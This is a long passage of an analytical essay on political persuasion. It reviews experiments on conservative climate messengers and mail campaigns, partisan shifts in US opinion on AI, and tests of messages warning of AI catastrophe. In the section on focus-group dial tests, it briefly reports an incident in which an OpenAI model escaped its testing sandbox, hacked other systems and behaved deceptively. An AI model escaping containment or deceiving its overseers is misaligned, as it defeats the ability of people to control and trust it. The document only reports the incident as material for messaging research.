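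A Republican who saw several of these and became more worried might have trusted Keys's military experience, identified with Taylor, or understood the science from Hayhoe. The researchers assigned each ZIP code to the whole campaign or to none of it, so the results can't separate these effects. Basis also used earlier tests of which ads worked to decide how to rotate them, so even a count of how often each video ran wouldn't show the effect of its speaker.

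The trial also compared conservative messengers only with no ads at all. It didn't test a version with an unknown narrator or a Democrat, so a well-made climate ad with any speaker might have done as well. The scientist in Motta and colleagues' experiment did about as well with conservatives as the soldier did, which makes this plausible.

To isolate the messenger's effect, researchers could have all four speakers read the same script and show each speaker in different ZIP codes. They would need a much larger survey, because dividing the roughly 270 Republicans in the advertising areas among four speakers would leave about 68 each, and a comparison between any two speakers would have a margin of error of about 16 points.

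### Postcards from a conservative climate group

A mail campaign with a similar aim, by contrast, did not change recipients' main attitudes toward climate change. Carnes and Henderson (2025), in *Not Getting the Message on Climate?*, studied large-scale postcard mailings by an established nonprofit that promotes conservative solutions to climate change. The group based its messages on what had worked in survey experiments.

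Carnes and Henderson then showed the same postcards to people in a survey experiment. This time attitudes changed, but only when participants had to pay attention to the postcards. Just putting the postcard on the screen wasn't enough, even though people taking a survey have already agreed to look at what the researchers show them.

The third experiment used a real mail campaign again. To get people to look at the postcards, the researchers added scratch-off panels, like those on lottery tickets, to some of them. These did no better than ordinary postcards.

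The survey experiment is good evidence that inattention was part of the problem, but it doesn't rule out other causes, because mail differs from a survey in other ways. Survey participants usually answer questions minutes after seeing a message, while postcard readers may not hear from a pollster for days or weeks. People may also distrust unsolicited mail. The scratch-off test doesn't settle the matter, since a person can scratch the panel and throw the postcard away without reading the rest.

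The three experiments also didn't compare a conservative sender with a liberal or neutral one, so they provide little evidence on whether conservative messengers are more persuasive. They are good evidence that it is hard for any messenger to reach people by mail.

### How inattention shrinks an effect

A simple formula shows what inattention does to a message that works:

average effect on all recipients = share who read the message × effect on those who read it

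Suppose a postcard raises belief in human-caused warming by 6 percentage points among people who read it and has no effect on anyone else. The table shows what researchers would find depending on the share of recipients who read it. The last column gives the number of completed interviews they would need in each group, with and without postcards, for an 80% chance of detecting the effect on a question that splits people about evenly. All the figures are hypothetical.

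| Share who read the postcard | Average effect | Interviews needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 100%, as in a survey that requires attention | 6 points | 1,100 |
| 50% | 3 points | 4,400 |
| 20% | 1.2 points | 27,000 |
| 10% | 0.6 points | 109,000 |

When the effect is a tenth as large, researchers need a hundred times as many interviews to detect it. A mail study can therefore find no detectable effect even if the message persuades its readers just as well as it did in the survey. An effect that small can still make persuasion by mail expensive for the sender. At 0.6 percentage points, a group would have to mail about 167 postcards to change one person's mind, which would cost about $83 at 50 cents each.

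Mail can have measurable effects when the task is easier than changing minds. The Environmental Voter Project's *June 2022 Experiment Testing the Impact of Volunteer Postcards* reports that handwritten postcards raised turnout in a Colorado primary by 1.3 points. The postcards reminded people who already cared about the environment to vote. Public records show who voted, so researchers can measure small effects without interviewing anyone.

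The formula also makes the New Climate Voices results look surprisingly large. If half of the targeted Republicans paid attention to the ads, worry must have risen by 26 points in that half to produce an average rise of 13. Few survey experiments have moved people that much, even when participants had to read the message.

Repetition is the best explanation in the campaign's favor. If a voter had a 30% chance of watching each ad, and watching one didn't affect the chance of watching the next, the voter would have a 92% chance of watching at least one of seven. Some people ignore every political ad they see, so the real figure would be lower. But seven ads should still reach more people than one postcard, and video may hold their attention better.

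A conversation is harder to ignore than an ad or a mailing. In *Consensus Messaging Shifts Beliefs About Climate Change in a Field Experiment* (2026), research assistants went door to door and read US residents a script about the scientific consensus, and the residents' beliefs shifted. However, only 158 people took part, and those willing to talk to a stranger about climate change may be unusually open to persuasion. Door-to-door visits also take far more time per person than ads or mail.

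### Comparing messages when everyone reads them

If attention is so expensive, a campaign should at least use the message that works best on people who do pay attention. Jan Voelkel, Robb Willer, Neil Malhotra and their colleagues tried to identify that message in a megastudy, a large experiment that tests many messages side by side. It was a registered report, meaning the journal approved their plan before they had any results.

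*How to Talk About Climate Change Across Political Divides* (Reinhart and Pobis, 2026) describes a study of about 13,000 Americans. The researchers went through thousands of papers and picked the ten most-cited strategies for climate messages. Several messages changed attitudes toward climate science and policy among both Democrats and Republicans. Messages about the scientific consensus did most to strengthen belief that the world has warmed over the past century, but only by a few percentage points.

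The most effective message combined the scientific consensus with a warning about fake debates that make scientists seem divided, according to ScienceUpFirst. Researchers call such advance warnings inoculation. A message about protecting the purity of American land also had a relatively large effect.

These two messages stood out for their content, and neither depended on an unexpected speaker such as a general or a Republican senator. The consensus message does depend on trust in scientists, so its success with Republicans is further evidence that scientists can persuade some of them. But comparing complete messages can't show which messenger is most effective. If a message from a Republican politician beats one about public health, the difference could come from his party, his argument or the quality of the writing.

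None of the messages made people more likely to say they would donate to environmental organizations. If the researchers divided participants equally among ten messages and a control group, each group had about 1,200 people, and the margin of error for comparing a message with the control group was about 0.08 standard deviations. The messages could have had an effect smaller than that, but a large one is unlikely.

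In another megastudy, Danielle Goldwert and colleagues found that two messages led Republicans to take financial actions such as donating and committing to divestment, according to The Stanford Daily's *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (2026). One message said that collective action had worked before and that taking part could make people feel good and connected to others. The other was about the purity and sanctity of the land, much like the message that changed attitudes but not donations in the study by Voelkel and colleagues.

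The two studies' results may differ because they measured different things, or because testing many messages on many outcomes will produce a few successes by chance. Either way, changing people's beliefs about the climate doesn't reliably change how they use their money.

Larger comparisons suggest that most plausible messages have little effect. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* tested 11 approaches on 59,440 people in 63 countries and found small effects, mostly among people who weren't already skeptical. Gloomy messages about the consequences of climate change increased people's willingness to share information on social media the most. But about half of the approaches reduced the effort people put into a task that raised money for planting trees, and the rest had no effect on that effort.

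*Not everything that sounds plausible works* (University of Innsbruck, 2026) reports a test of 55 ideas for building support for a carbon price, only 11 of which had a detectable individual effect. If none of the ideas worked, chance alone would produce about three such results at the usual 5% level, so some of the 11 probably do work. But someone who picked an idea because it sounded sensible would more often than not have picked one with no detectable effect.

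### Dan Kahan's objection

Dan Kahan, a Yale law professor who studied how cultural groups form beliefs about risk, had long warned against turning laboratory results directly into campaigns. In a post for the Cultural Cognition Project, he distinguished two ways such studies can fail. A study lacks external validity if it doesn't capture how people think about the subject outside the laboratory. It lacks what he called operational validity if it captures this but produces nothing a campaign can use.

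He used his own experiment on geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate) as an example. He thought the experiment had correctly identified something about how people weigh climate science, but he called it "ridiculous" to think that mailing its text to skeptical men would end their skepticism. He wrote that something might produce the same effect in real life, but researchers would have to find it through field studies. He told colleagues who offered advice without doing such studies to "get off their lazy asses."

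Carnes and Henderson's experiments directly support this part of Kahan's objection. The same postcards changed attitudes in the survey but failed when sent by mail, and the obvious remedy also failed. In the abstract of a paper on the Cultural Cognition Project website, Kahan called for researchers and communicators to run field experiments together. Goldberg and colleagues did that, as did Carnes and Henderson.

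The message that works best in a survey may not work best in the field. If people ignore every message equally often, the effects shrink but their ranking stays the same. The ranking could reverse if the message that best persuades its readers is dull and fewer people notice it than a vivid one.

There is very little evidence on whether survey tests of messages predict their effects in the field. *Using survey experiment pretesting to support future pandemic response* found just one study that tested the same public health messages in both settings. That study compared four text messages about COVID-19 vaccine appointments. With only four messages, the correlation between the survey and field results would have to exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant.

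Kahan also doubted that people have real opinions about specific climate policies. Most know very little about them, so he thought surveys often record answers people make up on the spot. This is a serious problem for the experiments on party endorsements. In Van Boven and colleagues' study, Republican support for a carbon policy was 19 percentage points higher when participants were told their own party had proposed it, which may show how few of them already had an opinion. The problem is less serious for New Climate Voices, which measured whether people believed warming was happening and how much they worried about it.

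His strongest claim was that messaging is irrelevant to the conflict over climate change. He argued that people's positions depend only on knowing which side they and their opponents are on, not on any fact about the climate. If so, a campaign could succeed only by using messengers to change what people think their own side believes, and he doubted this would work.

The evidence since then counts against such a strong claim. Voelkel and colleagues used information about scientists to change Republicans' beliefs slightly, without suggesting that the Republican Party had changed its position. Pompeo and Serdarevic used a single statistic to change what Republicans thought their party's position was. Both were survey experiments, so Kahan could reply that neither approach would work outside a survey. The New Climate Voices trial is harder for him to dismiss, though it is only one trial and included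 a modest number of Republicans.

Kahan also expected campaigns about the scientific consensus to increase polarization. In the Cultural Cognition Project's *They've already gotten the memo!*, he argued that misunderstanding of what scientists think does not cause the partisan divide. The megastudy found no such backlash, since its messages moved Democrats and Republicans in the same direction.

A little evidence also comes from actual mailings rather than surveys. *Conservation outreach that acknowledges human contributions to climate change* reports on letters and reminder postcards that researchers mailed to US farmers as part of a federal program. Only some of the mailings mentioned climate change, and mentioning it did not make farmers less likely to act. That should reassure agencies that worry about mentioning it. But farmers who threw the letters away couldn't have reacted against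 them, so inattention may have hidden a backlash, just as it can hide persuasion.

### How long the effects last

Goldberg and colleagues surveyed people after the month of advertising but did no later follow-up, so we don't know whether the gains lasted until the 2020 election. Among the studies of conservative messengers, the best evidence on duration comes from the study of Hayhoe's recorded lecture at Dallas Baptist University, where most of the gains were still significant a month later. Those students had watched a full lecture, which is much more exposure than seven short ads.

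Voelkel doesn't expect a single message to have a permanent effect. He told Reinhart and Pobis that such messages "are not medical surgeries" and compared them to a session of physical therapy, which shows what would have to change for lasting improvement.

How quickly the effect fades matters greatly to anyone paying for a campaign. Suppose ads raise concern by 10 points and half of the remaining effect disappears every two weeks. The gain would be 2.5 points after four weeks and about 0.6 after eight. A group that wants to influence a November vote would then waste most of its money by advertising in August. A group that wants a lasting change in opinion would have to keep advertising or persuade people to keep discussing the subject among themselves.

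Fading could also explain part of the difference between the ads and the postcards. The ads ran for a month, so some voters probably saw one shortly before the survey. Researchers could measure how much fading mattered by surveying randomly chosen groups of recipients one day, one week and one month after a mailing. If attitudes had changed after a day but not after a month, the postcards would have had an effect that faded. If attitudes hadn't changed even after a day, inattention would be the more likely explanation.

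## Party signals and public opinion on AI

Public opinion about artificial intelligence (AI) in mid-2025 resembled climate opinion before the 1997 Kyoto debate. Democrats and Republicans were about equally worried, few voters had firm views, and most politicians had said little. By the fall of 2026, the president was attacking calls for stricter rules, a prominent senator on the left was trying to ban the most advanced systems, and Democrats were more worried than Republicans on most measures.

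### Four attitudes that polls mix together

Someone who is "worried about AI" may be uneasy about its growing use in daily life, distrust the companies that make it, want the government to regulate it, or fear that it will cause a catastrophe. These attitudes don't always go together. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, said his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks, although he also brought up *The Terminator*.

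Estimates of how many people fear a catastrophe depend heavily on the question asked. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Goddard's *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (2026) cites a Politico poll from the same month in which 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. But in a June poll described in Jain's *NEW POLL*, only 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. All three results can be accurate, because a person who puts the chance at 5% may be very concerned without thinking extinction likely.

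In Jain's poll, 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. Most people who expect extinction evidently don't let it affect their politics much. Party cues had the most influence on voters' opinions of climate policies they hadn't thought much about, so party leaders should be able to shift opinion on AI too.

### How the parties have moved

Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats in the early 2020s. Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, report that the share of Democrats who felt more concerned than excited about AI rose from 31% in 2021 to 51% in June 2025. The share of Republicans who felt this way fell 9 points after 2023, to 50%.

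Opinion of AI companies has divided more clearly along party lines. Republicans gained confidence in them between 2024 and February 2026 while Democrats lost it, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*. Axios reports that OpenAI scored 12 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats in the May 2026 Axios Harris poll on the reputations of 100 well-known companies, up from 1 point in 2024. In the same poll, 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year.

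YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* has the best trend data on concern about AI catastrophe, though it divides people by ideology instead of party. Liberals and conservatives were about equally worried in 2023. Since then, liberals' concern has risen sharply, while conservatives' has hardly changed.

| Measure | Years | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
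| More concerned than excited about AI (Anderson and Bishop) | 2023 to 2025 | 46% to 51% | 59% to 50% |
| Little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly (Pew Research Center) | 2024 to 2026 | 59% to 65% | 60% to 53% |
| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively (Pew Research Center) | 2024 to 2026 | 54% to 74% | 70% to 61% |
| Concerned that AI will end humanity (YouGov) | 2023 to 2026 | 42% to 61% (liberals) | 45% to 44% (conservatives) |

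The third row is the weakest evidence that the parties disagree about AI itself. Trump replaced Biden between the two surveys, and partisans usually have more confidence in the government, and in the military, when their own party is in power.

The partisan gap in opinion about the pace of AI widened within a few months. In late May 2026, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans told YouGov (2026) that AI was advancing too quickly. In late July, YouGov found 68% and 56%. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a late-September AP-NORC poll that found 76% and 54%. The gap was 5 points in May, 12 in July and 22 in September, though the last poll came from a different organization and used different wording. If each YouGov poll included about 400 Republicans, the margin of error for their 10-point drop would be around 7 points, so the drop was probably real but could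 have been much smaller.

Some polls cast doubt on whether Republicans are warming to AI. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 41% to 35% among Republicans in a year. They were still the most trusting group, but their trust fell the most. In an NBC News poll reported by Allan Smith (2026), Republicans were evenly split, with 33% positive about AI and 33% negative, while Democrats were negative by 56% to 20%. A Fox News poll in April found that 53% of Republicans had a favorable view of AI. NBC's figure is probably lower because a third of Republicans in its poll gave a neutral answer or none.

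### Agreement on rules, less on whether the government has done enough

How much Democrats and Republicans appear to agree on regulating AI depends on what pollsters ask. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports a survey of 1,330 adults from February and March 2026. In it, 77% of Democrats, 72% of independents and 53% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. The center calls this view bipartisan because a majority of each party holds it, but the 24-point gap between Democrats and Republicans is larger than the 18-point gap on warming after the 1997 debate.

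The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found much smaller gaps in a June survey of 1,007 likely voters. Among Democrats, 82% preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation, as did 77% of Republicans. Similar majorities wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems (88% and 83%) and thought companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it (84% and 83%). With about 340 Republicans in the sample, the margin of error for a difference between the parties is at least 5 points, so the survey can't distinguish a small gap from none. But its results are hard to reconcile with a 24-point gap on the same attitude.

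Supporting an off switch and saying the government has done too little probably reflect different attitudes, because only the second requires a Republican to criticize a Republican administration. The institute is also an advocacy group, and in three of its main questions it asked people to agree or disagree with a safety measure that sounds hard to oppose. Its forced-choice questions are more informative because they also include the opposing argument.

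Other polls have found Republican support for AI rules when the questions don't mention politicians. In a May survey by Fox News, 77% of Republicans and 83% of Democrats gave priority to protecting the public interest. *Survey shows bipartisan support for federal AI safety regulations* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports strong support in both parties for a federal AI agency and a government-designed test for developers.

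Democrats and Republicans agree less when the question involves other countries. Six in ten Democrats told Fox that the United States should coordinate with other countries on regulation, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act alone. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, Republicans were 11 points more likely than Democrats to support export controls on AI. According to Goddard's account of the Politico poll, Trump's voters were especially likely to want to keep a lead over China. A Republican leader who wants to turn the party against AI regulation could therefore use an argument that many of its voters already accept.

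### What leaders have been saying

Trump opposed slowing AI development because China might gain an advantage, Ortutay and Sanders report. In December 2025 he had signed an executive order telling his administration to sue states that regulate AI and withhold funds from them (Sanders and Schneier 2026, *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*). By September 2026 he was opposing stricter federal guardrails and calling criticism of AI another "hoax" (Leubsdorf 2026, *Trump's adamant AI stance*). He had used the same word about climate change.

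Partisan media have started to sort voices on AI into political sides. *President Trump Notes AI is Being Politicized* (Sundance, 2026), a post on the conservative blog *The Last Refuge*, set the president against Barack Obama, Elon Musk and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. A reader who knew nothing about AI policy would learn from it that Obama wanted regulation and Trump didn't.

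Republican leaders have not all followed him. Sanders and Schneier note that Congress almost unanimously defeated an earlier attempt to stop states from regulating AI. Leubsdorf describes how Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, a strong Trump supporter in a tight race for reelection, reversed himself and urged state regulators to stop issuing new permits for data centers, the large computing facilities that AI needs. Abbott dissented over a local issue, though, and did not warn Republicans that AI could be catastrophic. In *The AI Factions*, Gage (2026) divides the Republican side into a "Tech Right," which wants one federal law to override state rules, and "MAGA Populists."

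The clearest signal from the left is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. The bill, which hasn't become law, would pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. A poll found that 68% of voters supported it, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026). If Democrats make up 45% of voters and all of them backed the bill, more than 40% of other voters must have backed it too.

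Support for a ban also depends on the alternative. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, respondents preferred a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66% to 21%. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports an October study in which just over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

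None of these figures measures how Republican support will change once voters associate a ban with Senator Sanders. In Van Boven and colleagues' experiment, a Democratic label alone substantially reduced Republican support for carbon pricing. *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* (Cervantes, 2026) reports that Sanders has also proposed giving the public half of the largest AI companies through a sovereign wealth fund. A conservative who fears superintelligence could easily decide that the ban is part of the same program.

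### Whether Republicans have heard Trump's position

A party cue can influence only people who receive it, and *Trump and AI*, a survey of 1,007 likely voters on September 15 and 16, suggests that many Republicans hadn't received this one.

| Likely voters, September 2026 | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Approve of Trump's handling of his job | 4% | 77% |
| Approve of Trump's handling of AI policy | 4% | 40% |
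| Not sure about his handling of AI policy | 10% | 42% |
| Put safety before innovation in AI | 80% | 73% |
| Think Trump puts innovation first | 63% | 42% |
| Think Trump puts safety first | 3% | 28% |

Republicans were less likely than Democrats to know that Trump put innovation first, and more than a quarter of Republicans thought he put safety first. Some probably assumed that a president they liked agreed with them. As they learn otherwise, loyalists will probably move toward his position, while those who care about the issue will probably become less happy with how he handles AI.

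The same table helps explain why Democrats may be reacting more. Merkley and Stecula attributed part of Republicans' climate skepticism to a reaction against Democratic leaders, and the reverse may be happening on AI. Trump's position is fairly clear, while Democratic leaders have been slow to take one. If out-group cues matter here too, Democrats should be turning against AI because Trump favors it, and YouGov's figures do show that liberals' views shifted while conservatives' views stayed the same.

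### What the timing can and can't show

The change in Republicans' views fits a cue effect. They became less worried about AI and more confident in AI companies as their party's leader returned to office and embraced the industry. The partisan gap in OpenAI's reputation opened over the same two years. The gap for Anthropic was only 1 point. Axios says that company infuriated the administration by refusing to lift safeguards against using its technology for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. We would expect this difference between the companies if Republicans had taken their view of each one from how the president treated it.

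But there are other possible explanations for the same facts. Anthropic also had a much better reputation overall, ranking 15th to OpenAI's 68th, and Axios notes that companies with better reputations generally had smaller partisan gaps. The largest rise in Democrats' general concern, 15 points, came between 2021 and 2023, while Biden was president, so Trump's embrace of AI can't have caused it. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 is a more likely cause.

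The drop in Republicans' concern about the pace of AI doesn't match the timing of Trump's September statements either. It came between May and July, and the AP-NORC poll taken two weeks after his September 14 post found their concern at about its July level. The share of Democrats who were concerned seemed to rise, from 68% to 76%. They might have been reacting to Trump, but Ortutay and Sanders report that the heads of leading AI companies were calling for a slowdown that month.

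Democrats and Republicans also differ in how AI might affect them. Axios suggests that part of the shift reflects younger voters, who lean left and worry about entry-level jobs. In its poll, 40% of Democrats expected AI to harm their careers and wages, compared with 32% of Republicans. The evidence on age is mixed. AP-NORC found more concern about the pace of AI among people under 30 than among those over 60, but the AI Policy Institute found that 41% of voters under 35 were more concerned than excited, compared with 73% of those 65 and older.

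The timing is consistent with party cues having changed opinion on AI, particularly on the companies, but it doesn't prove that they did. There is less evidence for this than even the 2012 study of Congress and climate concern had.

### Predictions of a partisan split

Sophie Borwein and colleagues think the public's beliefs about AI are ready for politicians to exploit. In their study, which Dolan (2026) summarizes in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, they asked roughly 6,000 adults in the United States and Canada how AI would affect prices, product quality and jobs. They then used a statistical method to sort people by the pattern of their answers and found four groups.

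The people most optimistic about AI expected it to help workers and lower prices, and favored retraining and education for those who lose their jobs. Those who felt most threatened expected companies to replace workers to save money, and favored policies that would delay or prevent this. These beliefs already lined up with people's politics. Borwein and colleagues conclude that a politician could win support by appealing to either the fears or the hopes.

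This is a reasonable argument about jobs, but it may not extend to catastrophe. A person who thinks AI will lower prices can also think it might escape human control. The study also collected data at only one point in time, so it can't show whether people took their beliefs from party leaders or were drawn to a party that already agreed with them.

The opposing argument is that distrust of technology companies crosses party lines. Winsor (2026), in *‘Smart Republicans Are Terrified’*, finds it striking that neither party has claimed the issue even though large majorities of both want tougher rules. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrat and Republican Politicians Are Both Terrified*, makes the same complaint. In data from October 2025, Clearer Thinking found that political alignment had no significant effect on people's overall concern about AI, although conservatives worried slightly less about inequality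 and discrimination.

Voters have trouble saying which party they trust on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Only about half of those who identify with a party preferred their own. When Fox asked which party would handle AI better, 51% chose the Democrats and 46% chose the Republicans, which shows how a question can make people look more partisan than they are. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, however, reported a significant Democratic advantage in September.

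The November 2026 midterms offer some support for the opposing case. Gage counts 41 local ballot measures on data centers, 40 of which went against the industry. The Tech Right's main political network had separate arms for supporting Democrats and Republicans. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. That question combines AI with a local dispute about electricity and land, so the result is little evidence of how voters view catastrophe. A Republican can vote against a data center near his town and still side with Trump on whether to slow AI down.

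The two predictions are less opposed than they look, because a politician can still claim an issue that no party owns. The Annenberg survey shows how divided opinion might then become. In that survey, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump. This 65-point gap was the smallest among the eight issues covered, but most people still answered along party lines once the question named two politicians.

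### What experiments have tested

No published experiment appears to have told randomly selected participants where party leaders stand on AI regulation or AI catastrophe and then measured the participants' own views. The closest is *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), which tested whether ChatGPT persuades people less when they think it favors the other party.

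In one study, 2,144 Americans discussed an economic misconception, such as the supposed benefits of rent control, with ChatGPT, which tried to correct it. Beforehand, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data was skewed toward sources on the other party's side. In the strongest version, they also saw a picture of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, with a politician they would probably dislike (Trump for Democrats and Nancy Pelosi for Republicans).

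Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without a warning, and by 0.86 points, or 28% less, with the strongest warning. Participants given the strongest warning also wrote more and argued more, which DiGiuseppe and Robison take as a sign of party loyalty. The warning lowered general trust in chatbots by 0.10 standard deviations and support for politicians using AI to research policy by 0.24 standard deviations. The effects did not differ significantly between the parties.

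The experiment is direct evidence that linking an AI company to the other party can make people think less of its product. It supports the idea that Democrats could come to view OpenAI less favorably because of Trump. But no one in the experiment saw Altman with a politician from their own party, so it doesn't show that Republicans would view OpenAI more favorably for the same reason. Participants also had a practical reason to doubt the product, since they had just read that the training data was skewed.

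*Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization* (Wang, 2026) describes another experiment, registered in August, with 600 to 800 participants and no results yet. Participants reflect on their economic or cultural identity before answering questions about AI policy. The experiment doesn't vary what any leader says.

A direct test would give everyone the same description of a safety rule and vary who is said to support it: nobody, Trump, Senator Sanders, a Republican who disagrees with Trump, or leaders of both parties. Researchers should then ask people both what they think of the rule and how much they fear catastrophe. They would learn more by running the test soon, while many Republicans still aren't sure what they think of Trump's AI policy.

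## Who should voice warnings of AI catastrophe

A few researchers have tested warnings about AI on the public, but apparently none has attributed the same warning of catastrophe to several speakers. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) comes closest. In July and August, the firm presented scripts about AI risk to focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who used dials to show their reactions.

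The first script said people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives with an account of a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its sandbox (a closed testing environment), hacked others and behaved deceptively. Most participants had never heard of it, many were horrified, and catastrophe no longer seemed far-fetched to them.

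The second script changed both the speaker and the content, so we can't tell which changes made it do better. It dropped the executives, added a real event, acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction, and replaced a weak argument that AI makes people dumber. People in focus groups also influence one another, and the report doesn't give the number of participants.

Participants in the first round supported six policies, including government testing and a "kill switch," whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A campaign for specific rules may therefore not need to convince people that catastrophe is likely.

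### Tests of AI messages

*The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports an Institute for Family Studies survey of almost 6,200 Americans. The institute, which opposes blocking state AI laws, asked respondents whether they agreed with five quotations without telling them whose words they were.

| Author of the quotation | What it argues | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
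| Pope Leo XIV | AI developers must cultivate moral discernment | 60% |
| Senator Josh Hawley, Republican | AI works against the working man and serves a rich elite | 44% |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | AI will speed up science and improve lives | 38% |
| David Sacks, White House AI adviser | Government should cut red tape so American companies win | 35% |
| Marc Andreessen, investor | Developing AI is a moral obligation | 32% |

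The Pope's sentence probably did best because few people object to moral discernment, so the results should not be read as a ranking of messengers. None of the quotations was about catastrophe, either. The institute could have measured each speaker's effect by showing the names to a random half of participants and comparing the two halves.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 unattributed messages on six themes. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans each saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about the risk of AI wiping out humanity did worst. That theme ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

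In a forced ranking, some message always comes last, even if every message is persuasive. The ranking also measures which messages people prefer, and those may not be the ones that would change their minds. Trippenbach and colleagues are advocates who want the public to demand AI rules, so they had a practical reason to ask what would motivate people. Their result helps with that, but it doesn't show that warnings of extinction fail to persuade.

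They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to connect with dangers they have never experienced. The ranking didn't test these explanations, and the first fits the results poorly. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also concern mass death, but they did better than messages about extinction, especially among Trump voters and the oldest participants. People may find it easier to take a danger seriously if they already recognize it.

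*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,142 Americans received either good or bad news about AI's effect on the environment, from either a scientist or a journalist. A control group read nothing. The table shows how far each version moved participants' beliefs about AI's environmental effect, on a scale from −100 (negative) to +100 (positive).

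| Speaker | Good news | Bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Scientist | +20.4 | −28.4 |
| Journalist | +20.7 | −30.4 |

The content had a large effect, while the speaker made almost no difference. Among the many other outcomes, the speaker significantly affected only whether people wanted a refrigerator with AI. But the two speakers were quite similar, because the journalist was reporting scientists' findings. The experiment doesn't show how people would react to speakers they see as political allies or opponents. Bad news about the environment also lowered people's expectations of AI's effect on humanity by 10.5 points, so news of one specific harm can influence how people see AI in general.

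An older study suggests that trust in the source matters, but its groups were small, like the focus groups. In April 2023, the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory surveyed 350 Americans before and after they read or watched a news item about AI and extinction, with 50 people for each item. Awareness of AI as a possible cause of extinction rose among 52% of those who saw an item from *The Economist* and about 30% of those who saw one from Fox News, which participants also trusted less. The margin of error for that difference of about 22 points in awareness is about 19 points.

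The outlets carried different stories, and the story can affect the result even within one outlet. A *Time* article by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky raised participants' average estimate of the chance of extinction by 11 points. Another *Time* article raised it by about 4, roughly the same as the Fox article.

### Who is already speaking

Some of Trump's religious and political allies have warned about AI. Perrigo's *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate* describes a May 2025 letter from the Reverends Samuel Rodriguez, who spoke at Trump's first inauguration, and Johnnie Moore, who advised his first campaign. They wanted AI tools that cure diseases, but "not autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control." They also wrote that the United States must win the AI race, so their call for caution did not reject Trump's main goal.

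In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce the risk of AI catastrophe, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was broad scientific agreement that superintelligence could be developed safely, and strong public support for developing it. The signers included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who had chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

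Bannon also signed a May 2026 letter to Trump from the conservative group Humans First. According to Axios' *Scoop*, more than 60 Trump allies asked in the letter for mandatory testing and government approval of the most powerful AI systems before release. They warned that such systems could help people design bioweapons or break into critical infrastructure. More than 30 of the signers were pastors, according to The Washington Stand's *The MAGA Revolt Against AI Reveals a Deeper Battle Over Authority* (2026).

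That same month, Pope Leo presented *Magnifica humanitas*, an 82-page encyclical on AI. Catholic News Service's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* reports that he chose the word "disarmed" to get people's attention. The encyclical's main subjects include inequality, work, autonomous weapons and the concentration of power, so its warning is broader than one about losing control of AI. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, said at the launch that AI companies need "moral voices that the incentives cannot bend."

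Some of the most informed warnings have come from people who quit AI companies. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, although he expected to lose his shares as a result.

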